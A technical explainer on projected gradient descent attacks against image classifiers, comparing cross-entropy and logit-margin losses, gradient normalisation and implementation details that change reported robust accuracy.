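# Cross-entropy and logit-margin losses in projected gradient descent attacks, and how implementation details change reported robustness

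## How a projected gradient attack measures robustness

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most common way to test whether an image classifier still labels an image correctly after someone has deliberately made small changes to it. The attack uses the classifier's gradients to find the pixel changes that would most increase a loss function, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats. Researchers run it over a test set and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly afterwards. PGD attacks differ in their loss function, usually cross-entropy or a margin between the classifier's raw scores, and in smaller details such as the step size, the starting point and the treatment of the gradient. These choices can lead to quite different robust accuracies for the same classifier.

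An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example if the classifier now gets it wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to a natural image x under some measure of distance and that the classifier mislabels. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. It dates the gradient-based version to 2013, when two research groups arrived at it independently.

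PGD is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its architecture and weights. Real attackers seldom know that much, but according to NIST, testers assume it to find out how a system performs against a worst-case adversary.

### The perturbation budget

The test needs a limit on how far the image may change, because without one an attacker could replace a cat with a dog. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under a limit of 0.7 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could have scored 70% under that limit. The attack must have been too weak to find changes that would have fooled the classifier.

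Researchers write the budget as ε and measure it with a norm. Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. Under the L2 norm, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, it uses 4/255 for L-infinity.

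L∞ and L2 budgets are not on the same scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that L2 budget changes each value by only about 2.3/255, but the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels and change those much more. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm tracks human perception especially well. Croce and colleagues treat resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

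### Why the attack needs a loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability.

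An attack succeeds when the classifier ranks a wrong class highest, but a gradient method cannot directly use this yes-or-no condition. Suppose the attack scored an image 1 if the classifier got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. A small change to one pixel of a correctly classified image almost always leaves the score at 0, so the gradient is zero. The score jumps to 1 at the boundary between the correct class and a wrong one, where the gradient does not exist, and is flat again on the other side. An attack that followed this gradient would never leave its starting point.

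Carlini and Wagner faced the same difficulty. They describe the misclassification constraint as "highly non-linear" and tried seven smoother objectives to replace it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use the term "surrogate" for the function the attack maximises in place of the real goal. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.

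A surrogate loss can be higher for an image that the classifier labels correctly than for one that it mislabels. Suppose there are three classes, and one candidate image gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The classifier is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. Another candidate gives the true class 0.45 and one of the wrong classes 0.54, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that selects the image with the highest loss would choose the first, which the classifier labels correctly. The logit-margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues regard this kind of mismatch as a deeper problem than a loss that is hard to optimise, because with a badly chosen loss even a perfect optimiser may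 return an image that the classifier labels correctly. They encountered this mismatch in several of the defences that they re-examined.

### One run of the attack

Write x for the original image, y for its true label and $x_t$ for the image after t steps. Each step of PGD then has the form

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\text{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{normalise}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)\Big)$$

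where L is the loss and α the step size. It is easiest to follow with a single pixel value. Let that value be 100 on the 0–255 scale, with an L-infinity budget of 8 and a step size of 2.

1. **Random start.** The attack adds noise drawn evenly from −ε to +ε to every pixel value. The example pixel may end up anywhere from 92 to 108; say it lands on 105.
2. **Gradient.** The code runs the image through the classifier to get the loss, then backpropagates to find how fast the loss would change with each pixel value. Training uses the same machinery to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves.
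3. **Normalisation.** The raw gradient can be of any length, so the code converts it into a step of unit size under the chosen norm. For L2 it divides the gradient by its Euclidean length. For L-infinity it keeps only the sign of each entry, since that is the direction in which the loss rises fastest when the limit applies to every pixel separately.
4. **Step.** The code multiplies the result by α and adds it to the image. If the sign for the example pixel is positive, the pixel moves from 105 to 107, and on the next round to 109.
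5. **Projection.** A value of 109 exceeds the budget, so the code pulls it back to 108. Under L2 it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε again.
6. **Clipping.** The result must still be an image. A pixel that started at 250 has a budget reaching up to 258, but the code stops it at 255.

The code repeats steps 2 to 6 for a fixed number of rounds, then feeds the final image to the classifier. It counts the attack as successful if the predicted label differs from y, regardless of the loss.

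Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier against an attack with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, and used 20 steps for their hardest test. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a pixel that starts at one edge of its range cannot reach the other edge, 16 away. Twenty steps are more than enough to cross it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a recent study of small classifiers, also uses 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. It runs the attack from three random starting points and counts an image as robust only if all three runs fail.

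### Where two implementations can part ways

Almost every part of the update can be implemented in different ways, and the label "PGD-20" specifies only the number of steps.

| Part of the attack | Common choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random point within the budget | The original image |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Logit margin, or a rescaled version of it |
| normalise() | Sign for L-infinity, division by length for L2 | The raw gradient |
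| Step size α | Fixed | Reduced as the run goes on |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1 | 0 to 255, or standardised inputs |
| Image tested at the end | The last one | The one with the highest loss, or any that fooled the classifier |
| Number of runs | One | Several random starts, keeping any success |

Gradient normalisation is easy to get wrong when implementing PGD from a written description. Croce and Hein define PGD with the plain gradient in the formula and mention a few lines later that L-infinity attacks use the sign of the gradient. Implementing the formula without that remark produces a different attack.

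Errors in pixel scale are harder to notice. Many classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the attack code applies its budget after that step, and the standard deviation is 0.25, a nominal budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 2/255 in the actual image. Durgule avoids the problem by not standardising, so every gradient is taken with respect to raw pixel values.

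An untargeted attack increases the loss for the true class, while a targeted attack decreases the loss for the target class. NIST's summary describes PGD as minimising the loss, which is accurate only for targeted attacks.

Stored images hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, while the attack works with continuous values. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting successes, because their changes are often small enough for rounding to undo them. By contrast, the order of projection and clipping makes no difference under L-infinity, where both operations confine each pixel value to an interval.

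### Two separate origins

PGD and the margin loss come from different lines of work. PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed as a quick attack that takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with several smaller ones. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring several steps, which is that they can move the image to a point where the loss peaks.

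Mądry and colleagues then argued for PGD as a standard test. For individual images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. But their evidence concerned cross-entropy loss, and an attack can cause more misclassifications without reaching a higher cross-entropy, as the three-class example shows.

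Carlini and Wagner had designed their margin loss a year earlier for a different attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Mądry and colleagues used the loss in PGD, which is why "CW" in a table of PGD results usually refers to the loss and not to Carlini and Wagner's full method.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack checks only the images along its own path.

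Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly before any attack. A weak attack leaves 50 correct, and the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of 50%. A stronger attack fools the classifier on all the images that the weak one did and on ten more, which leaves 40. Nothing about the classifier has changed. Those ten images had adversarial examples within the budget all along, and the weak attack missed them. The true figure may be 40%, or 25%, or zero, but it cannot be above 40%, because anyone can feed the 50 altered images to the classifier and watch it get them wrong. If some third attack fooled the classifier on three of the remaining 40, the bound would fall to 37%, even if that attack did worse overall. (Some evaluations count only the images that the classifier got right to begin with. Forty out of 90 is 44%, so it matters which denominator a paper uses.)

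The measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier fell as the attack got stronger. It was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under one step of FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. A weak attack therefore overstates a model's robustness, which gives anyone proposing a new defence an incentive not to look too hard for a stronger attack.

Measured robustness can be much higher than true robustness when the attack is weak. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image they tried. Croce and Hein later re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers with a stronger set of attacks and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Researchers can also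 compute a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer, but Croce and colleagues warn that this bound is often well below the true value.

### Robust training and masked gradients

PGD can fail against a classifier because few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, or because they exist but the gradients do not lead to them.

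Adversarial training aims at genuine robustness by generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that worst-case loss. The method takes a good deal of computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same architecture reached 95.2% on these images with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The method's success also depends on how strong the inner attack is. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples FGSM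 produces but had no robustness against PGD.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as the case where the local gradient does not usefully line up with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. The defence applied random preprocessing to its inputs, and a plot of its loss surface showed many spikes where a gradient method would get stuck. Holding the randomness fixed made the surface much smoother, though a substantial trap remained. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list other causes, including operations with no derivative, numerical instability, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode.

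Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Using attacks designed to get around this, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They saw no sign that adversarial training, which was also among the nine, masked its gradients. They also note that all such evaluations are hard because a defender has to rule out every attack, when a single working one is enough to break the defence.

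## What cross-entropy and the logit margin each tell the attack to do

The loss in a PGD attack determines which pixel values go up and which go down. For an image with true class y, the two usual losses are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Cross-entropy rises whenever the true class loses probability, whichever classes gain it. The logit margin, $z_m - z_y$, compares the true class $y$ only with its strongest rival $m$, the wrong class that currently has the highest logit.

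The two are close relatives. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, point out that the margin is the sum of two cross-entropy terms, one that lowers the probability of the true class and one that raises the probability of the strongest rival. In symbols, $L_{\text{margin}} = -\log p_y + \log p_m$, because the softmax denominators cancel. Rearranging gives

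$$L_{\text{CE}} = L_{\text{margin}} - \log p_m$$

Cross-entropy is therefore the margin plus a second term, which is large when even the strongest rival has a low probability.

### The two gradients

Cross-entropy depends only on $p_y$, but the denominator of $p_y$ contains every logit, so every class enters the gradient. Differentiating with respect to the image gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i - (1 - p_y)\nabla_x z_y$$

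The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1 - p_y$, so the last term can be shared out among them:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{CE}} = (1 - p_y) \sum_{i \neq y} w_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_y}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Each gradient $\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$ is the direction that most quickly raises one wrong class relative to the true class. Cross-entropy takes a weighted average of these directions over all the wrong classes, then multiplies it by the total probability of being wrong. The margin has a simpler gradient:

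$$\nabla_x L_{\text{margin}} = \nabla_x (z_m - z_y)$$

The two gradients differ in size because only the cross-entropy gradient has the factor $1 - p_y$. They also differ in direction because cross-entropy averages over all the wrong classes, while the margin uses only one. A change to the attack code can remove the difference in size without affecting the difference in direction.

The size factor is useful in training because images the classifier already gets right with confidence barely change the weights. In an attack it is a drawback, because the images that need the largest change in logits to be misclassified have the smallest gradients. Whether this slows the attack depends on whether the code normalises the gradient, which the next section covers.

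Consider an example with three classes, the first of which is correct. Logits of (8, 2, 1) give the true class a probability of 0.9966, so the size factor is about 0.0034. The weights on the two wrong classes are 0.73 and 0.27. If the attack changes the logits to (3, 2.9, 1), the size factor rises to about 0.51 and the weights become 0.87 and 0.13. The size factor has grown about 150-fold, while the mix of directions has changed only moderately.

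A moderate change in the weights can still reverse the direction in which cross-entropy moves a pixel. Suppose the image has two pixels, and that at two points the gradient of $z_2 - z_1$ is (4, 1) and the gradient of $z_3 - z_1$ is (2, −6). The margin gradient is (4, 1) at both points. At the first point, the cross-entropy average is 0.73 × (4, 1) + 0.27 × (2, −6), or about (3.46, −0.88), so cross-entropy lowers the second pixel while the margin raises it. At the second point, the average is about (3.74, 0.09), and the two losses agree on both signs.

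### When the directions agree

With two classes there is only one rival, and its weight is 1, so the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction. Cross-entropy reduces to $\log(1 + e^{L_{\text{margin}}})$, which increases with $L_{\text{margin}}$. An attack that uses only the direction of the gradient therefore takes the same steps with either loss.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies targeted attacks, which lower $-\log p_t$ for a chosen class t. Its images are meant to fool other classifiers as well, so a large lead for the target class is an advantage. In the two-class case that the paper works through, the size factor is now $1 - p_t$, which is close to 1 at the start and shrinks as the target's probability rises. So an untargeted cross-entropy attack has its weakest gradients at the beginning, and a targeted one has them at the end.

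With more classes, the directions depend on how far the strongest rival is ahead of the other wrong classes. The ratio of any two weights is $e^{z_i - z_j}$, and the logit of the true class has no effect on it. Suppose the strongest rival leads the other wrong classes by 2. With ten classes in total, it gets 48% of the weight. With a thousand, it gets 0.7%, and it would need a lead of 6.9 to get half. Real classifiers seldom give all the other classes the same logit, so these figures exaggerate the effect of the number of classes.

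Cross-entropy can still help the attack when its weight is spread over many wrong classes, because its direction, like the margin's, contains the full term $-\nabla_x z_y$, which pushes the true class down. The two directions differ only in which wrong logits they push up. With many rivals of similar strength, the upward pushes may partly cancel, leaving an attack that mostly suppresses the true class without promoting any particular replacement. Xie and colleagues see some value in having several directions to explore, but they also say that this may make it hard to concentrate the attack on the best one.

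The averaging fades as logits grow. Multiplying every logit by a constant leaves the predicted class unchanged, but it stretches the gaps between the wrong classes, and the weights respond to those gaps exponentially:

| Logits, true class first | Size factor 1 − p_y | Weight on strongest rival | Weight on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 1) | 0.0034 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (16, 4, 2) | 0.000007 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
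| (40, 10, 5) | about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.993 | 0.007 |

By the last row, the cross-entropy gradient points in almost exactly the same direction as the margin gradient but is about ten trillion times smaller. If it shrinks far enough, the computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes the limit in terms of logits, where the direction becomes a "label-flip" vector that raises one class and lowers another. The directions also converge when the attack has already succeeded and one wrong class dominates. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) analyses the cross-entropy gradient in that region, where the other classes contribute almost nothing to the sum.

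There is a neat way to put the margin and cross-entropy on a single scale. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, smooth the maximum in the margin loss by replacing it with

$$\frac{1}{\mu} \log \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\mu (z_i - z_y)}$$

As μ grows, this approaches the ordinary margin. At μ = 1, its gradient is a weighted average with the same weights $w_i$ as cross-entropy. The cross-entropy gradient therefore has the same direction as the gradient of a margin loss with a soft maximum, and scaling up the logits by a constant has the same effect on that direction as raising μ.

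### Consistency

The choice of loss affects where the maximum lies as well as the direction of each step. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. The margin is consistent in the sense that matters most here, because it crosses zero exactly where the prediction changes. If the largest margin within the budget is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Robey and colleagues prove this for any classifier, without assuming it is linear or smooth.

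Cross-entropy has no such threshold. In the earlier example with three classes, it was 0.92 for the image that the classifier got right and 0.80 for the one that it got wrong. This reversal comes from the $-\log p_m$ term in the identity $L_{\text{CE}} = L_{\text{margin}} - \log p_m$. The margins, −0.29 and 0.18, put the two images in the correct order, but $-\log p_m$ is 1.20 for the first image and only 0.62 for the second, because the wrong classes split their probability in the first image.

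A cross-entropy below log 2, or 0.69, guarantees a correct prediction, since the true class has more than half the probability. With K classes, a cross-entropy above log K guarantees a wrong prediction. Between these thresholds, the prediction can be right or wrong. This range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand. For example, if a thousand-class classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.0011 and every other class slightly less, the prediction would be correct despite a loss of 6.8.

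Robey and colleagues trace the problem to using the same loss for training and attacking, which have opposite goals. Cross-entropy, with logarithms taken to base 2, is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Minimizing it works for training because lowering the bound pushes the error down. But an attacker wants to increase the error, and raising the bound doesn't guarantee that the error will rise.

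They also give a small example in which a perfect optimiser fails. A linear classifier maps the input $(x_1, x_2)$ to the logits $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. The image is (0, −1), so the logits start at (1, 0, 0) and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the image by an L2 distance of up to 0.8.

At the starting point the two wrong classes tie, so cross-entropy weights them equally. Lowering $x_1$ favors one and raising it favors the other, so their contributions to the gradient in $x_1$ cancel. The attack therefore only raises $x_2$, which lowers the true class's logit. This path ends at the highest cross-entropy within the budget, 0.97, where the logits are (0.2, 0, 0) and the classifier is still right. The margin loss instead targets one of the two wrong classes and divides the budget equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. This gives logits of about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the attack succeeds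 even though the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

The example depends on the norm. If each input could change by 0.8 separately, as under an L-infinity budget, the attacker could lower the true class's logit and raise a rival's without a trade-off. Both losses would then be highest at logits of (0.2, −0.8, 0.8) or the mirror image, and both would produce an adversarial example. So the inconsistency of cross-entropy hurts the attack only when the budget forces a trade-off between lowering the true class and raising a rival.

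It is also likely to matter more for less confident classifiers. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 classifiers trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. Their average confidence was 0.67, excluding a few classifiers with unusually high or low confidence. Confidence that starts at 0.67 does not have to fall far before the loss enters the range where the same cross-entropy value can mean either a successful or a failed attack.

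### When the strongest rival is the wrong one to follow

Consistency concerns only the maximum of the loss, which a gradient attack may never reach. The margin loss has an added difficulty because it uses only the wrong class with the highest logit at the current step. When a different wrong class takes the lead, the gradient changes direction abruptly, and the steps spent on the first class may be wasted. Often a worse problem is that the lead doesn't change, so the attack can keep targeting a class that can't overtake the correct one even when another class could.

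Suppose the attack may change a single input by any δ from −1 to 1. One rival class's logit is $1 - 0.9\delta$ below the true class's, and another's is $1 + 1.2\delta$ below. The first rival gets closest at δ = 1, where it is still 0.1 behind. The second overtakes the true class as δ nears −1, where it is 0.2 ahead. At any positive δ, the first rival has the higher logit, so following the margin's gradient increases δ. A run that starts at a positive δ therefore ends at δ = 1 and fails, while a run that starts at a negative δ succeeds.

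A single random start therefore succeeds half the time. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy example of this kind, in which two random starts succeed 75% of the time. In a more extreme version, where the hopeless rival leads over most of the range, two starts succeed only 25% of the time. Cross-entropy does not solve the problem. In the example with δ, it depends partly on the second rival even when the first leads, which moves the dividing line from 0 to about 0.14, but runs that start beyond that line still fail.

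One remedy is to drop the maximum and attack one wrong class at a time, maximising $z_t - z_y$ for each t in turn. For a linear classifier, each difference is linear, so gradient steps cannot get stuck in a poor local maximum. Gowal and colleagues show that in this case one run per wrong class always finds the best attack, provided the allowed set of images is convex. Neither the margin nor cross-entropy has this guarantee with the same number of random starts.

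They also tested ordinary PGD with two starts on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. It succeeded on 96.2% of the inputs that an attack could fool. It fooled all of them when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.4% when just one was. A good classifier has few wrong classes within the attack's reach, so this weakness is most visible on the models that are hardest to attack.

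The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues can construct cases where the ordinary attack does better, but the argument for separate targets is still persuasive. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) also object that the maximum considers only one class per step, and they too attack classes separately. To limit computation when there are many classes, they try only the few wrong classes with the highest scores.

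It is less clear how many wrong classes a thorough attack needs to try. Schwinn and colleagues found that attacks on their CIFAR-10 classifiers mostly confused a few pairs of classes, such as cats with dogs and cars with trucks. The other classes may be out of reach, or some of the pattern may come from the attack itself, which was untargeted and used a rescaled margin loss that tends to push toward the wrong class that already scores highest. To address the second possibility, they added random noise to the classifier's outputs so that the attack would explore other classes.

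### Why Carlini and Wagner chose the margin

The margin became a standard choice after Carlini and Wagner compared it with six other objectives. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, so it minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where f should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier predicts t, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. They tested each f on 1,000 random instances, searched for the best c in 20 rounds, and allowed 10,000 optimisation steps per round. These are their results for handwritten digits with randomly chosen target classes, using the same method as their final attack to keep pixel values valid:

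| Objective | Success rate | Average L2 change when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| The same, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| The same, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

Of the objectives that always succeeded, the logit margin needed the smallest average change. (The 3.22 for the probability margin averages only the 44% of cases where it worked, presumably the easier ones.) Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its changes were about 25% larger than the logit margin's. It needed the largest average change of all seven objectives, and Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, but three of the others failed on roughly half of the instances.

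Their explanation concerns the constant c. They report that the gradient of the cross-entropy objective averages about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. c therefore has to be very large for the attack to start moving the image. Once the image has moved, the same c makes the cross-entropy term far outweigh the term that keeps the change small. With logits, a single value of c works for the whole run, because the target's logit changes almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example.

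This explanation fits the objective that uses the target's probability directly, since that probability hardly moves at first, and the search found an average c of a million there. It fits $-\log p_t$ less well, because that gradient has the size factor $1 - p_t$, which starts near 1. The growth from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ looks more like the factor $1 - p_y$ for the true class, and the printed formula is somewhat unclear about which class it refers to. The fifth objective also uses a logarithm of the target's probability, and it came within about 3% of the logit margin. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against objectives built on raw probabilities than against cross-entropy itself.

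The result also does not carry over directly to PGD, which enforces its budget by projection and has no constant c to balance. Xie and colleagues have since used the margin between probabilities, one of the objectives that often failed in 2016, and report strong results. Their attack takes the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does not hinder it.

### The confidence constant

The version of the loss that Carlini and Wagner finally adopted has one more parameter, κ. Written for an untargeted attack that maximises its loss, it is

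$$L_\kappa = \min\Big(\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,\; \kappa\Big)$$

The margin loss stops rising once the strongest wrong class leads by κ. With κ = 0, the gradient becomes zero as soon as the image is misclassified. With κ = 5, the attack continues until the wrong class leads by 5 logits, which makes it about 148 times as probable as the true class. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes κ as a minimum margin of confidence that also determines when the attack stops.

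Stopping makes sense in an attack that minimises the change, because the attack can then focus on making the change smaller. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for this, and used larger values to produce examples that would also fool a second classifier. PGD with a fixed budget doesn't try to shrink the change, and an image counts as misclassified whether the wrong class leads by 0.1 or by 10. So κ should make little difference to robust accuracy, as long as the code applies it on the correct side.

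This is easy to get wrong because the original formula is for a targeted attack that minimises its loss, so it uses a maximum with −κ where the version above uses a minimum with κ. If a programmer switches to the untargeted margin and maximises it, but keeps the original maximum with κ = 0, the loss and its gradient are zero for every correctly classified image. The attack then never leaves its starting point, and the classifier appears almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered images.

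## Taking the sign of the gradient, and what happens when it is left out

The factor $1 - p_y$ makes the cross-entropy gradient tiny when the classifier is confident. Taking the sign of the gradient removes the effect of this factor, because the sign of a number does not depend on its size. If the code omits the sign and does not normalise the gradient in some other way, the factor scales every step, and a cross-entropy attack on a confident classifier may hardly move the image.

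### Why the sign gives the steepest step

For a small change v, the loss rises by about $g^\top v = \sum_i g_i v_i$, where g is the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues define the direction of a PGD step as the v that makes this sum largest without exceeding a norm of 1:

$$v^* = \arg\max_{\|v\| \le 1} \; g^\top v$$

Under the L-infinity norm, each entry of v can take any value between −1 and 1 regardless of the others, so the attack can choose each one separately. The best choice is +1 where $g_i$ is positive and −1 where it is negative, which is the sign of the gradient. The loss then rises by $\sum_i |g_i|$ per unit of step size.

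Under the L2 norm, the entries share a single limit, $\sum_i v_i^2 \le 1$, so the best direction moves pixels with large gradients further than the others. That direction is $g / \|g\|_2$, the gradient divided by its length.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient is (4, 1). If neither pixel may move by more than 0.01, the sign step is (0.01, 0.01) and raises the loss by about 0.050. The longest allowed step along the gradient is (0.01, 0.0025), which raises it by about 0.0425. With an L2 limit of 0.01 instead, a step along the gradient raises the loss more than a step along its sign, by about 0.041 compared with 0.035.

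*Adversarial flows* (2024) treats the signed gradient as a form of normalised gradient descent under the L-infinity norm. It also points out that FGSM uses the whole budget in a single sign step of size ε. If the loss were linear, this step would be the best possible attack. In a real classifier, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the derivation does not show that repeatedly taking the steepest step leads to the highest loss.

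### What normalisation cancels

For any positive number c, sign(cg) = sign(g), and dividing by the L2 length cancels c just as well. With two classes, where the two gradients differ only by such a factor, a normalised attack therefore follows the same path under either loss in exact arithmetic. (On a computer, $1 - p_y$ can round to zero, which the next section covers.)

With three or more classes, the gradients of the two losses also point in different directions, and normalisation leaves most of that difference. Taking the sign removes some of it. At one point in the earlier two-pixel example, the margin gradient was (4, 1) and the cross-entropy average was (3.74, 0.09). Both have the sign (1, 1), so an L-infinity attack takes the same step with either loss. An L2 attack would move the second pixel about ten times as far with the margin loss as with cross-entropy.

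This happens because taking the sign amounts to dividing each entry of the gradient by its own absolute value, which gives every pixel its own step size. L2 normalisation divides all the entries by the same number, so they keep their relative sizes. With L2 normalisation, the step size α is roughly the L2 length of each step, as *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes, though projection may shorten it.

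A raw-gradient step adds α times the gradient itself, so its size depends on the gradient's scale. This is a problem for the margin loss as well as for cross-entropy. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but makes the margin gradient ten times as large. An evaluator using raw steps could therefore report different robust accuracies for two classifiers that make the same prediction on every image.

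### Forty steps with and without the sign

Suppose an attack starts from the original image and runs for 40 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the gradient for a given pixel stays constant.

| Gradient for the pixel | Raw-gradient attack | Sign attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Moves 0.000004 in 40 steps | Uses the whole budget in 10 steps |
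| 0.5 | Uses the whole budget in 20 steps | Uses the whole budget in 10 steps |

A change of 0.000004 is about a thousandth of one brightness level in a stored image, so rounding to the nearest level would erase it. The two rows could easily describe the same pixel under the two losses. With two classes and a margin gradient of 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient is 0.00001 when the model gives the true class a probability of 99.998%.

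In practice the cross-entropy gradient grows as the true class loses probability, which might seem to rescue the raw-gradient attack. A simple model shows how little this helps. Take a two-class classifier whose margin is linear in the image, let $m_0$ be the true class's initial lead in logits, and let G be the L2 length of the margin gradient. Each raw margin step reduces the lead by $\alpha G^2$. Each raw cross-entropy step reduces it by $\alpha G^2 / (1 + e^m)$, where m is the current lead. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, and the budget is ignored, the number needed to reach the boundary is

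$$N_{\text{margin}} = \frac{m_0}{\alpha G^2}, \qquad N_{\text{CE}} = \frac{m_0 + e^{m_0} - 1}{\alpha G^2}$$

Without the sign, an attack using cross-entropy needs about 4 times as many steps as one using the margin loss when the initial lead $m_0$ is 2 logits, 30 times as many when it is 5, and 2,200 times as many when it is 10. A sign attack needs $m_0 / (\alpha \|g\|_1)$ steps with either loss, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the margin gradient's entries.

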